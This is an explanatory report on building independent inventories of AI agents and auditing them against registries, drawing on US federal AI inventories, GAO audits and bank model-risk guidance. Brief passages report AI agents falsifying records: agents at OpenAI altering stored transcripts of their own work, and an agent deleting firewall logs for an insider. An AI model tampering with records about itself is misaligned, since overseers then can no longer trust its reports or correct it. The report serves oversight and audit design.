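# Independent inventory and audit of the AI systems running in an organisation

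## What an independent inventory is and what it checks

An inventory of AI systems is a list of the AI systems that an organisation runs, usually with an owner, model, version, location and set of permissions for each. An independent inventory is a second such list, built from records that the people and software in charge of the AI systems cannot write or alter. An audit compares the two lists, investigates each difference and reports the result to someone with the authority to act on it. Accountants have long checked stock and equipment in roughly this way. AI adds a complication because some AI systems can take actions, and one with enough access could edit the records about itself.

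A model is the trained system, such as Claude or GPT, that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is software in which a model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a search, querying a database or sending an email, that tools then carry out. Hundreds of agents can use the same model, and an agent can switch to a different model without its users noticing. The management system is the software and staff that start, configure, update and stop the models and agents. In most organisations, the management system also produces the inventory, so an agent started outside that system is missing from the inventory, and checking the inventory alone cannot reveal the omission.

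### When an idle agent counts as running

Many agents are idle most of the time. For example, an agent might start at two o'clock every Monday morning, read the week's invoices and stop. On Tuesday afternoon, no machine is running any part of it and no model is processing its requests, but its instructions, schedule and working credentials still exist. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, uses "triggers" for the conditions on which an agent acts. A schedule is one trigger and an arriving email is another. A workable rule for an inventory is to count an agent as running for as long as a trigger can start it without anyone making a new decision and its credentials still give it access to something.

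This rule makes the auditor's job harder, because a single look at the machines finds only the agents running at that moment. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, treats an observation as evidence only about the moment the auditor made it. So the auditor either collects records for longer than the longest interval between scheduled runs (an agent that runs quarterly may appear only once in three months of network logs) or reads the schedulers and credential stores directly.

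Both lists also need the same rule for what to count, or they will differ even when nothing is missing. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that some agents create sub-agents for parts of a task. A sub-agent that runs for forty seconds probably does not need its own entry.

### Four ways a report can be wrong

The most obvious error in an inventory is a missing entry for an agent that is running. Such an agent is unregistered, whether or not anyone meant to hide it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that 82% had discovered a previously unknown agent in the past year, most often in internal automation and scripting. It also found that 41% had done so more than once, though the wording leaves unclear whether this is a share of the whole sample or of the 82%. In the same survey, 68% reported high confidence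 in their view of their agents. This is compatible with the 82% figure, since a firm that has recently searched for unknown agents and found some has some reason to feel confident, but the Alliance treats the two figures as a contradiction. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. The survey is decent evidence that unregistered agents are common, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

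An entry can also be out of date. It may describe an agent that stopped months ago or, more worryingly, mark an agent as retired when it still runs on schedule every night. Only 21% of the Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring agents. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum* lists lingering access and unintended agent activity among the risks of retiring them late.

A registry entry can also name the wrong model or version. This happens when a team upgrades and forgets to update the registry, or when a provider points an old name at a new version. A provider can also deliberately serve a cheaper model than the one it named, and the mismatch may look the same to the customer.

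Finally, someone can falsify the record by changing a log or report so that it shows something other than what ran. Agents at OpenAI did this in July 2026 to the stored transcripts of their own work. Unlike omission, staleness and misnaming, falsification requires intent, though not necessarily the agent's. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has write access.

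A system may be missing from the list by accident or on purpose, and the gap looks the same either way. Checking the list against almost any second record, even one the same team keeps, will reveal an accidental omission. Revealing a deliberate omission requires a record that the person or AI agent responsible cannot alter.

### Testing in both directions

Suppose a small company's registry lists 10 agents. An auditor gathers bills from model providers and software vendors, network logs of connections to their servers, and a list of the programs and scheduled jobs on the company's own machines. Together, these records show 12 agents.

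| Agent | Registry | Bills | Network | Machines | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary agents | listed | yes | yes | yes | entries correct |
| Invoice reader | listed with an older model | newer model | yes | yes | wrong version |
| Meeting summariser | listed | no | no | no | out-of-date entry |
| Developer's test script | absent | yes | yes | yes | unregistered |
| Helpdesk agent inside purchased software | absent | yes | yes | no | unregistered |
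| Document sorter using a model on a local machine | absent | no | no | yes | unregistered |

The completeness test checks whether each of the 12 agents that the auditor found is in the registry. Three are missing. The accuracy test checks each of the registry's 10 entries against the outside records. The meeting summariser does not appear in those records, and the entry for the invoice reader gives the wrong version.

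Twelve agents are running and the register has 10 entries, so comparing the totals would have suggested only that two agents were missing. Nine agents appear on both lists, which means that three running agents are unregistered and one entry matches nothing that is running. The totals would differ by two however many agents the lists shared, and even two lists of equal length could have no agent in common.

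Twelve is also only a minimum. The document sorter calls no outside provider, so it appears only in the machine records. If it ran on a laptop that the auditor's collector did not cover, it would appear in none of the three sets of records.

The method comes from stocktaking. Under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 501 Audit evidence*, a 2010 standard from Britain's Financial Reporting Council (since replaced by a later edition), an auditor at a stock count can trace items from the count records to the shelves and from the shelves to the records. *Willis & Adams International*, a McGraw Hill textbook case set in a warehouse, uses the trade name "floor to sheet" for the second check, which tests whether the records are complete.

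*DOD Financial Management* (2026) shows how much the direction matters. In it, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, tested Air Force equipment held by contractors. At a site in Florida, the auditors drew 58 items from the Air Force's stock system and could not find 14 of them. The contractor had sent all 14 back, but the system still listed them as on site. Checking in the other direction, the auditors picked 38 items they could see and found 4 that the system did not properly record. In San Antonio, 31 of 68 records had errors, and the auditors could not trace 27 of 36 items in front of them to a record. GAO's summary combines the San Antonio results as 58 items out of 104 that it "could not locate", but 27 of those 58 were the items that the auditors could see and could not trace to a record.

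GAO projected the results of its list-to-item checks to the full list at each site, estimating error rates of about 24% and 46%. It did not project results from the items its staff picked out on the floor. Agents pose the same sampling problem. An auditor can draw a random sample of registry entries, but sampling unregistered agents fairly requires another list that covers them, such as a list of all machines or invoices.

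The Air Force system also held no serial numbers, so the auditors could not tell two items of the same type apart, which accounted for 6 of the 27 failures in San Antonio. They had to use the contractors' own numbering to do the test. Agents that share one access key cause the same problem, because a bill broken down by key shows one user where there may be five agents. When an agent works under an employee's login, the network log shows the employee instead of the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, periodically reconciling the registry against the live agents, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in the registry. Few organisations seem to be close to this. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could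 not clearly separate agent activity from human activity.

### Two kinds of independence

Auditing standards grade evidence by its source. The PCAOB considers evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain directly more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly. It also says that asking staff is never enough on its own. The *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body for auditors who work within organisations, take a similar position. "Independent" can mean two things here, and an organisation can have either one without the other.

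Organisational independence concerns whom the auditor answers to. The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that would stop internal audit from doing its work without bias, and it requires the head of internal audit to report directly to the board. In the IIA's Three Lines Model, first-line staff deliver the organisation's products and services and manage the associated risks. Second-line staff are specialists, in security or compliance for instance, who monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line. For AI agents, the first line would be the teams that build and run them, and the second might be a security group that keeps the registry. The IIA's earlier paper on the model says the second line is never fully independent of management, whatever its reporting lines. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new statement replaced that paper on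 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), a summary written for an accounting firm, reports that the core structure survived.

According to the IIA's earlier paper, internal audit protects its independence partly by declining to give assurance on anything it runs or has recently run. If an internal audit department builds and operates the second AI inventory, someone else therefore needs to audit that inventory.

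Technical independence depends on who can write to the collector (the software that gathers the second set of records), the credentials it uses, and the storage that holds its results. If the management system can push an update to the collector, or an agent can delete files from the storage, the second set of records is not technically independent, even if the person reading it is honest. The Australian Signals Directorate covers part of this by recommending that agents be isolated so that they have no write access to logs.

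An internal auditor who reports to the board might ask the platform team, which runs the agents, for an export of the registry and the logs. The auditor is free to write whatever the evidence supports, but all the evidence has come from the system under examination. Even a provider's bill is weaker evidence if the platform team supplies it as a spreadsheet. Under a PCAOB rule, an auditor who is given electronic information that the company received from outside should find out how the company handled it, and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent changes. The auditor can avoid most of this problem by downloading the bill from the provider's site.

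In the reverse case, an engineer on the platform team sends a copy of every log to a separate account where neither the agents nor the team's own software can change it. Even if these records are excellent, the head of the platform team decides whether anybody looks at them and whether bad news reaches the board.

### The cost of a second system

The main objection to a second system is that it costs money, gathers sensitive data and gives attackers something new to break into. The concern about data is valid, because agents' logs are large and often repetitive, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, and agentic systems hold users' prompts, internal documents and access keys. Copying all of that elsewhere creates a second place to steal it from. A collector that can read every machine in the company is an attractive target even if it stores very little.

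Defenders of a second system usually reply that it can be small, read-only and on separate credentials, which is mostly convincing for an inventory. Finding an unregistered agent requires only a machine name, a credential, a model and a time, not the text that the agent read or wrote. An intruder who took over a read-only collector would get a useful map of the company's agents, but could not use the collector's permissions to start or change an agent.

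The reply is weaker against falsified records. To show that someone has altered a transcript, an auditor needs an earlier copy of it, or at least a digital fingerprint (a short code that changes if the text does) that the collector took when the agent wrote the entry. Fingerprints are small and reveal almost nothing about the text, but they can't show that an entry was false from the start. The collector's credentials are also not truly separate if the administrators who run the agents can reset its password, or if an agent holds those administrators' rights.

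## The US federal AI inventories and the auditors who checked them

Since December 2020, US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI, and several government auditors have checked the lists. None of the auditors seems to have built a second record of the kind described above. They read the agencies' documents, interviewed staff and looked for gaps. They found many errors this way, but could not have found a system that nobody at the agency had written down or mentioned.

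### Where the duty comes from

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed near the end of his first term, told agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. Congress put this requirement into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, which also requires agencies to share their lists with each other and publish them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issues the instructions for the inventories. Its current policy is memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which replaced a Biden-era memorandum and kept the annual inventory.

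The Act's requirement runs only through 2027, as GAO noted in *AI in Small Business Contracting* (2026). OMB has set no end date of its own, but it can withdraw a memorandum without a vote in Congress.

### What goes on the list

Each entry describes a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Because entries are defined by purpose, a single entry for summarising case files might cover one model or forty agents in six offices.

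The form has fields for a name, a bureau, a contact address, the stage of development, the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, the vendor and any personal data involved. Agencies also record whether the use is "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to credit. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies answer further questions about testing, monitoring and appeals.

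The form has no field for the model's version, the machines it runs on or the permissions it holds. An auditor could not tell from even a complete entry whether the vendor had replaced the model since the agency filed the form. The most useful field for an auditor is probably the one naming the system's Authorization to Operate, the security approval for a federal IT system. These approvals are recorded separately, so an auditor could start from the approved systems and look for AI missing from the inventory.

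On paper the coverage is broad. Agencies must list pilots, uses they are still buying or building, recently retired uses and AI embedded in other software, and OMB tells them to include a use when in doubt. The main exemptions are:

- the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, which do not file these inventories
- AI that forms part of a national security system
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop an AI application for the agency, the AI already influences decisions about people, or the agency has approved its move into operations

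Agencies can also leave some entries out of the public version where the law allows, but OMB forbids them from omitting an entry because it would be embarrassing.

OMB also names 20 common uses that an agency can report once each, however many offices have them, as long as they are not high-impact. They include transcribing meetings, drafting documents, generating code and managing security controls. The rule saves a lot of paperwork, but coding and security agents can have unusually broad access to an organisation's systems, and an agency can report all those it uses for the same purpose in a single entry.

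Agencies compile the lists themselves, largely by asking their staff. NASA's *AI Inventory* (2026) describes collecting entries from an internal working group on AI. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that the research and analytics unit at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) produces the agency's inventory. The same unit oversees a data warehouse that supplies some of the AI systems on the list, so it is partly reporting on its own work. OMB reviews what agencies submit, but only against its required fields.

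### What the government-wide audits found

GAO's first broad check, *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), covered 23 large civilian agencies. The auditors compared each agency's fiscal year 2022 inventory with the federal instructions and interviewed officials. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, of which only about 200 were in operation. The other three said they had none.

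Five of the 20 inventories gave comprehensive information for every use listed, though those agencies could still have left out many others. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, such as a missing stage of development or no indication of whether the agency could release the entry. Two inventories contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

GAO told all 15 agencies to fix their inventories. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) also covered nine of them, none of which had yet satisfied the auditors. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had tried in March 2024 by giving GAO its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it. In February 2026 GAO found that the department's newest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). GAO had checked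 the inventory's contents but had not tested whether the systems worked as described.

The 2025 report covered 11 agencies with inventories, whose listed uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282. GAO identified the generative uses from the entries' names and summaries, then asked the agencies to confirm its classification. The Department of Veterans Affairs did not reply in time, so its figure is GAO's unconfirmed classification. The auditors also found duplicate entries and empty fields, but judged the data good enough for a general overview.

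The increase is surely real, but the figures are a poor measure of how much AI was running. GAO chose these agencies because they had reported generative AI, so they may not be typical. And 159 of the 282 generative uses were still ideas, purchases or projects in development.

The government-wide totals need similar care:

| Inventory year | Uses listed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1,200 | 20 of the 23 agencies in GAO's audit |
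| 2023 | about 700 | consolidated public list |
| 2024 | 1,757, later 2,133 | 41 agencies for the later figure |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 agencies |

The apparent fall between 2022 and 2023 probably comes from what each count included, since GAO used the agencies' own inventories and FedScoop took its figure of 700 from a consolidated list. For 2025, Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives growth of 105%, while FedScoop gives nearly 70%. Both are right, but the larger figure starts from the 1,757 uses in the first version of the 2024 list, while the smaller one matches the later total of 2,133. The first version therefore left out about 18% of the uses in the later total, and the 2025 total may also grow.

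Tracking a single system from year to year is even harder. Some agencies' entries lack unique identifiers, and the consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024 omitted them entirely, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. OMB's 2025 guidance still lets agencies remove the identifier column from their public lists.

### Disagreements about what counts

Some of the errors are disagreements about definitions. In February 2024 GAO looked at the two cybersecurity uses in the DHS inventory and concluded that one of them, a tool for scoring threats, was not AI. According to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is 'not accurate'* (2024), GAO said the mistake raised doubts about the reliability of the whole inventory. Listing a tool that is not AI is fairly harmless in itself, but it suggests that nobody had compared the entry with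 the tool, and the same carelessness could leave a real AI system off the list.

Changes to what counts as research and development can also lower an agency's total, even if the agency retires no systems. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because new guidance had clarified the definition.

The sharpest disputes are over the high-impact label, because it determines which safeguards apply. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), its internal watchdog, criticised the agency over a pilot that used AI to look for fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

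The disagreement is over the words "principal basis". An agency can argue that a flag is not the principal basis for a decision if an official reviews the file before acting. DHS takes roughly this view of ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants for use in immigration enforcement. According to EconoTimes, officers check the leads before they act, and DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact. The counterargument is that the software has still picked which people an official looks at. This seems stronger where officials have far more files than they can read, since a borrower whom the model doesn't flag may never face a review. An auditor could measure how much officials rely on the flag, for instance by counting how often they overrule it, but the inventory form has no field for this.

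Reclassifying a use can also remove information about it. DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the new version with the one from January. Customs and Border Protection had downgraded an identity app for travellers from high-impact, given no reason and erased its earlier answers about risk management. DHS explained that another system, a search tool for visa records, was downgraded because its output was not a principal basis for any decision. Both downgrades may be correct, but an outsider can assess the reasoning only for the second.

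A second inventory would not settle any of these arguments. Network logs could show that a fraud model was running and who was using it, but someone would still have to decide whether its output was a principal basis for action.

### Uses that agencies left out

The SBA is the clearest case of a failure unrelated to definitions, because GAO could follow it over several years. The agency published no inventory for any year from 2021 to 2024. For the first three years, officials believed they had nothing to report, but the SBA had adopted a machine-learning system in 2021 to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programmes. Officials told GAO that they had missed it because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the Chief Information Officer, who runs the agency's technology.

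In 2024 the Small Business Administration (SBA) introduced a central form for reporting AI, and its internal list of AI uses grew to 21. The agency said on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not explain why, or determine whether the agency had sent the list to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions.

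The SBA paused all its AI uses in March 2025 and published an inventory on 12 March 2026, about six weeks after the deadline. The inventory listed seven uses, all with start dates in 2025. Officials told GAO that the agency had paused, shut down or never deployed the 21 earlier uses. OMB defines a retired use as one that was in the previous year's inventory and has since stopped. Under a literal reading, an agency that never reported a system and then stopped using it would never have to list it. GAO reads the rule more broadly, as covering anything an agency discontinued in the past year.

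The fraud pilot that the inspector general criticised was not among the seven. It appears to be the one the SBA launched in early 2026 with software from Palantir, a data analysis company. If so, its absence from an inventory for 2025 is less serious than it seems, although OMB wants agencies to list uses from the acquisition stage and encourages them to update their public lists during the year. The project was not secret, since SBA (2026) announced an expansion of the Palantir work in a July press release.

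The DHS inspector general reported in February 2025 that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its mandatory reporting, including facial recognition at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS already had the 66 on its internal inventory but excluded them from the public one without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. The inspector general also found that DHS had recorded 13 uses at least a year late and had no standard process for verifying compliance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

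In its July 2026 revision, DHS also disclosed a high-impact tool for immigration interviews that had already been operating for a full year, according to an analyst quoted by FedScoop. In the same revision, it deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant for staff who answer travellers' questions, without saying why. The Justice Department listed the FBI's use of Amazon's image-recognition software in its 2023 inventory but not in the next one, as FedScoop noted. An agency might delete an entry because it has stopped using the system, because the use no longer meets the criteria or by mistake. OMB's rules cover the first case by requiring agencies to mark a use as retired for one year before dropping it. When an agency skips that step, the public cannot tell why it deleted the entry.

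### Whether anyone looked at what was running

GAO's audit of the SBA relied on policies, documents, interviews and the agency's internal list. Its government-wide audits relied on the inventories, supporting documents and the agencies' answers to questions. None of these methods involves searching machines, network traffic or bills for AI that the agency had not mentioned. This is partly because GAO was assessing whether agencies followed the reporting rules, and the inventories exist mainly to inform the public and help agencies coordinate. Searching the computers of 23 agencies would also have cost far more and required access that agencies would probably have resisted giving.

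A closer audit of individual systems can still start from the agency's own list. In 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined five deployed high-impact uses from the IRS's inventory of 225. Two had no documented impact assessment and four had no records of data quality testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026). Staff said they had checked the data, and they may well have, but the auditors had little written evidence of it. Audits like this can expose weak documentation for systems on the list, but they don't test whether the list is complete.

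The Netherlands Court of Audit came closer to testing completeness in October 2024. It asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they were using or trying out, and they named 433. Only about 5% of these were in the government's public algorithm register. Registration was not yet legally required, so a missing entry did not necessarily break any rule. Because the court had compiled its own list, it could measure the gap in the register, which the US audits could not do for the federal inventories. But its list also relied on the organisations' answers, so 433 is a minimum, and any system an organisation did not know about would be missing from both lists.

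The SBA pilot suggests that contract records can provide an easier independent check on an AI inventory. In January 2026, about two months before the SBA published its seven uses, the agency signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for work that federal contracting documents called "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", according to Bracken. An auditor who compared the inventory with recent technology contracts would have had good reason to ask about the pilot, without access to any SBA computer. Contract records would still miss models that staff downloaded for free, AI features that vendors added to software the agency already owned, and agents that employees built with approved tools.

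## Banks' model inventories and their separate reviewers

GAO checked the federal inventories after agencies had filed them. In banking, US supervisors have expected large banks since 2011 to have reviewers start checking a model before it goes into use. A model here is a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Most models on banks' lists are much simpler than a language model, but banks have had 15 years of practice at listing them, checking them and debating what counts as a model.

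### The 2011 guidance

In 2000, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on validating models. In April 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, extended this guidance to a model's whole life in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call the document SR 11-7, after the number of the letter that came with it.

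The two agencies told banks to list every model in use, under development or recently retired. Each business line could keep its own list, but one named party was to maintain a list for the whole firm. Each entry was to give the model's purpose, use, restrictions, inputs and outputs, the date of its last update, and the names of the people who built and validated it. A variation of a model that needed separate validation was to have its own entry. An auditor could use this list, unlike the federal AI form, to check whether a model had changed since its last review. However, the list had no field for the machines a model runs on or the permissions it holds.

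The principle behind the reviews is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on three conditions:

- Incentives: reviewers should be separate from the developers and have no stake in whether the model passes. The agencies also suggested tying reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews.
- Competence: reviewers need the technical skill to analyse the model and enough knowledge of the business that uses it.
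- Influence: reviewers need formal authority, standing in the bank and support from senior managers, or developers can ignore them.

The agencies did not think a model's users could do this job, because users are less likely to question a result that favours them.

### One model's path through a bank

Suppose a lending team builds a model that estimates how likely small firms are to miss loan payments. Under the 2011 arrangement, the model's owner, usually in the business unit, reports it for the inventory and gives the validators the information they need. The developers document the theory, data and known weaknesses in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand it.

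Validators then look for faults in the model. They check whether the borrowers in the data resemble the bank's own, change the inputs slightly to see whether the estimates jump, and compare the results with another model's. Once some of the loans have had time to go bad, they compare the predictions with actual missed payments. If they find a serious defect, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only within tight limits, until the developers fix it.

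Internal auditors check that the inventory is accurate and complete, that the validators did their work on time, and that the validators had the skill and standing to object. They do not rebuild the model. They report to the board and do not assess their own work, as the Institute of Internal Auditors also expects. Examiners from the bank's supervisor then review the whole arrangement.

| Role | What they can see for themselves | What they take from others |
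|---|---|---|
| Owner and developer | code, data and intended purpose | how users apply the results |
| Validator | documents, test results and their own tests | that the owner has reported every model, and much of the explanation of how each one works |
| Internal auditor | the inventory, validation reports and records of use | most technical judgements about the model |
| Supervisor | the files and staff that examiners ask to see | the bank's account of which models it has |

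Almost everyone who handles a model after its owner depends on the owner having reported it. Even a validator who is good at finding wrong formulas won't find a model that nobody submitted. The 2011 guidance made internal audit responsible for testing whether the inventory was complete, but did not specify what auditors should compare it with.

### The 2026 rewrite and the British version

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had adopted in 2017. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), and the OCC issued the same text with its bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies kept effective challenge, validation and the principle that suppliers' models also need checking, but dropped many of the specifics. They expect the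 guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Britain took a different course with the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, which came into force in May 2024. The authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, applies the principles to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. According to its rulebook site, the authority had updated SS1/23 by August 2026, but the last column below describes the 2023 text.

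| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a model | quantitative | quantitative, and the method must be complex | quantitative or qualitative |
| Inventory | expected, including recently retired models | "common industry practice", with no mention of retired models | expected, including decommissioned models |
| Internal audit's check of the inventory | accuracy and completeness | not specified | not specified separately |
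| Timing of reviews | at least once a year | varies with the model | varies with the model's risk tier |
| Generative AI and agents | not mentioned | outside the guidance | no general exclusion |

The American rewrite of the guidance drops the auditors' duty to test whether the inventory is complete, which is the biggest loss for anyone who wants an independent inventory. It also drops the reference to retired models, which matters because auditors need a list of those models to check that they have really stopped running. Banks can still test completeness and list retired models, and many probably will. But the agencies now promise not to criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

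The British principles put more weight on personal responsibility. Each firm names a senior manager accountable for its control of models, and updates a self-assessment for its board at least once a year. The supervisor doesn't routinely collect these assessments but can ask for them. In the inventory, firms should also compare each model's intended use with its actual use, which could reveal that staff have quietly started using a model for a new purpose.

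The American agencies left generative AI and agents out of their guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. The guidance still covers other AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the rules for agents themselves. The newspaper's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies excluded the technology because it changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to govern it. Both seem right, since the guidance leaves banks responsible for controlling their agents but gives no instructions for listing them.

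### Reconciling the list with other records

*Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, a practitioner's guide for financial firms that run agents on Microsoft's cloud services, is unusually concrete about how to test completeness. The person who keeps the inventory exports records from up to six Microsoft sources. These include two administrators' consoles, a directory of agent identities, and an audit log that shows when someone created, changed or deleted an agent. The inventory keeper then merges the exports, matches the agents by identifier and calculates:

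match rate = agents found that are also in the inventory ÷ all agents found

The guide divides agents into three zones, with minimum match rates of 95%, 99% and 99.5%. If the exports show 1,000 agents and 992 of them are in the inventory, the rate is 99.2%, which is enough for the middle zone but not for the strictest. Even when the rate is high enough, each of the eight missing agents needs an open ticket. The guide has a separate check for inventory entries that match nothing in the exports.

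Some of the guide's most useful advice is about ways an inventory can look complete when it isn't. One of the consoles displays at most 500 agents, so a firm with 700 could export an incomplete list without seeing an error. The console also takes about 15 minutes to refresh, so an export may omit an agent that someone has just created. The guide also warns against "reconciliation theater", in which someone removes from the exports any agents that aren't already in the inventory and then reports a perfect match.

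Three different people must sign the result: the inventory keeper, a governance lead who repeats at least one test of each kind, and a compliance officer. They also store digital fingerprints of the files, linked to those from the previous round, so that later changes can be detected. These are good precautions, but the governance lead repeats the tests on files that the inventory keeper exported. If the keeper filtered an export, both would get the same wrong result. It would be safer for the governance lead to get a fresh copy from each source, as with a provider's bill.

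According to the playbook, the match rate covers only agents that appear in at least one of the six sources. A bank could therefore score 100% even if its staff ran dozens of agents on another company's cloud that appeared in none of them.

Its priorities are also debatable. A firm automatically fails if its inventory lists an agent as active that no longer exists, because this makes its official records false. If an agent marked as retired is still running, the firm is ordered to disable it but can pass the test if it is tracking the problem. Someone worried about what agents might do would probably treat the agent that is still running as the more serious failure.

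### Evidence that it works, and the complaint about paperwork

There is little public evidence on how well banks' inventories and reviews work, partly because US examination reports are confidential. An outsider can't tell how often examiners find a model missing from a bank's list.

The available survey figures are weak. Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle* reports research with the trade publication Risk.net in which 67% of investment banks, 58% of retail banks and 52% of commercial banks described their control of models as mature. "Mature" meant having a central inventory, risk tiers, independent validation and oversight. The banks assessed themselves, and Moody's sells advice to banks on this subject. The figures suggest that many banks don't claim to have even this basic structure, but they don't show whether it catches errors where it exists.

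The Standard's *U.S. bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that the OCC and Federal Reserve have begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. By October 2026, supervisors were also asking whether banks could track and audit AI agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Because banks do this mapping themselves, it has the same weakness as the federal inventories.

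Critics of the 2011 arrangement say it produced paperwork instead of safety. RiskTemplate (2026), which sells compliance templates, describes validation teams applying fixed annual reviews to models that updated in real time. The file could then be complete and on schedule but describe a model that had since changed. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main lobby group, asked in October 2025 for the guidance to be updated. After the rewrite, its president said the old guidance had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty".

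In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to judge the independence of model validation "by actions and outcomes", and suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which validation had led to changes in models. An auditor could count these cases. A low count might mean either that developers were careful or that validators were timid, so the auditor could then check how the approved models performed later. If many of them failed for reasons that a competent reviewer should have spotted, the reviews were probably a formality.

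The 2026 guidance goes further and puts the rigour of a review above the bank's organisational structure. This is sensible, but it makes the auditor's job harder, because a validator's rigour is much more difficult to verify than whether the validator and the developer have different bosses. The promise not to criticise banks may also reduce validators' influence. A validator in a dispute with a profitable trading desk could once warn that examiners would object, but that warning now carries less weight.

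### Where agents strain the arrangement

Some agents would have fallen outside the American definition of a model even without the exclusion. An agent that follows fixed rules to start payments may not estimate anything, in which case it is not a model under either US text. On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for what the US government now calls "Super Intelligence", with an emphasis on generative AI and agents. In it, the OCC notes that a simple rules-based agent authorised to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

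National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework also covers keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. Such records would greatly help an auditor. But the OCC says the framework creates no new expectations and banks need not assess themselves against it, so an examiner may ask for the records even though the framework itself doesn't require banks to keep them.

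Speed is another difficulty. Validation before first use is practical when a model takes months to build, but an employee can set up an agent in minutes. The playbook requires a new agent to be in the inventory within 24 hours in the strictest zone, seven days in the middle one and 30 days in the loosest. An agent in the loosest zone could run for four weeks and be deleted before its registration was due. The audit log should still show that someone created and deleted it, but this helps only if the bank keeps the log and somebody reads it.

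A validator's report also describes a system only as it was on the day of the test. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says that such validation may not be enough when model updates, new prompts or a supplier's changes can alter a system's behaviour. The playbook requires owners to reconfirm an agent's entry after a material change, such as a new model or data source, but it relies on the firm's own logs to detect these changes. Those logs may not show when a supplier puts a different model behind the same name.

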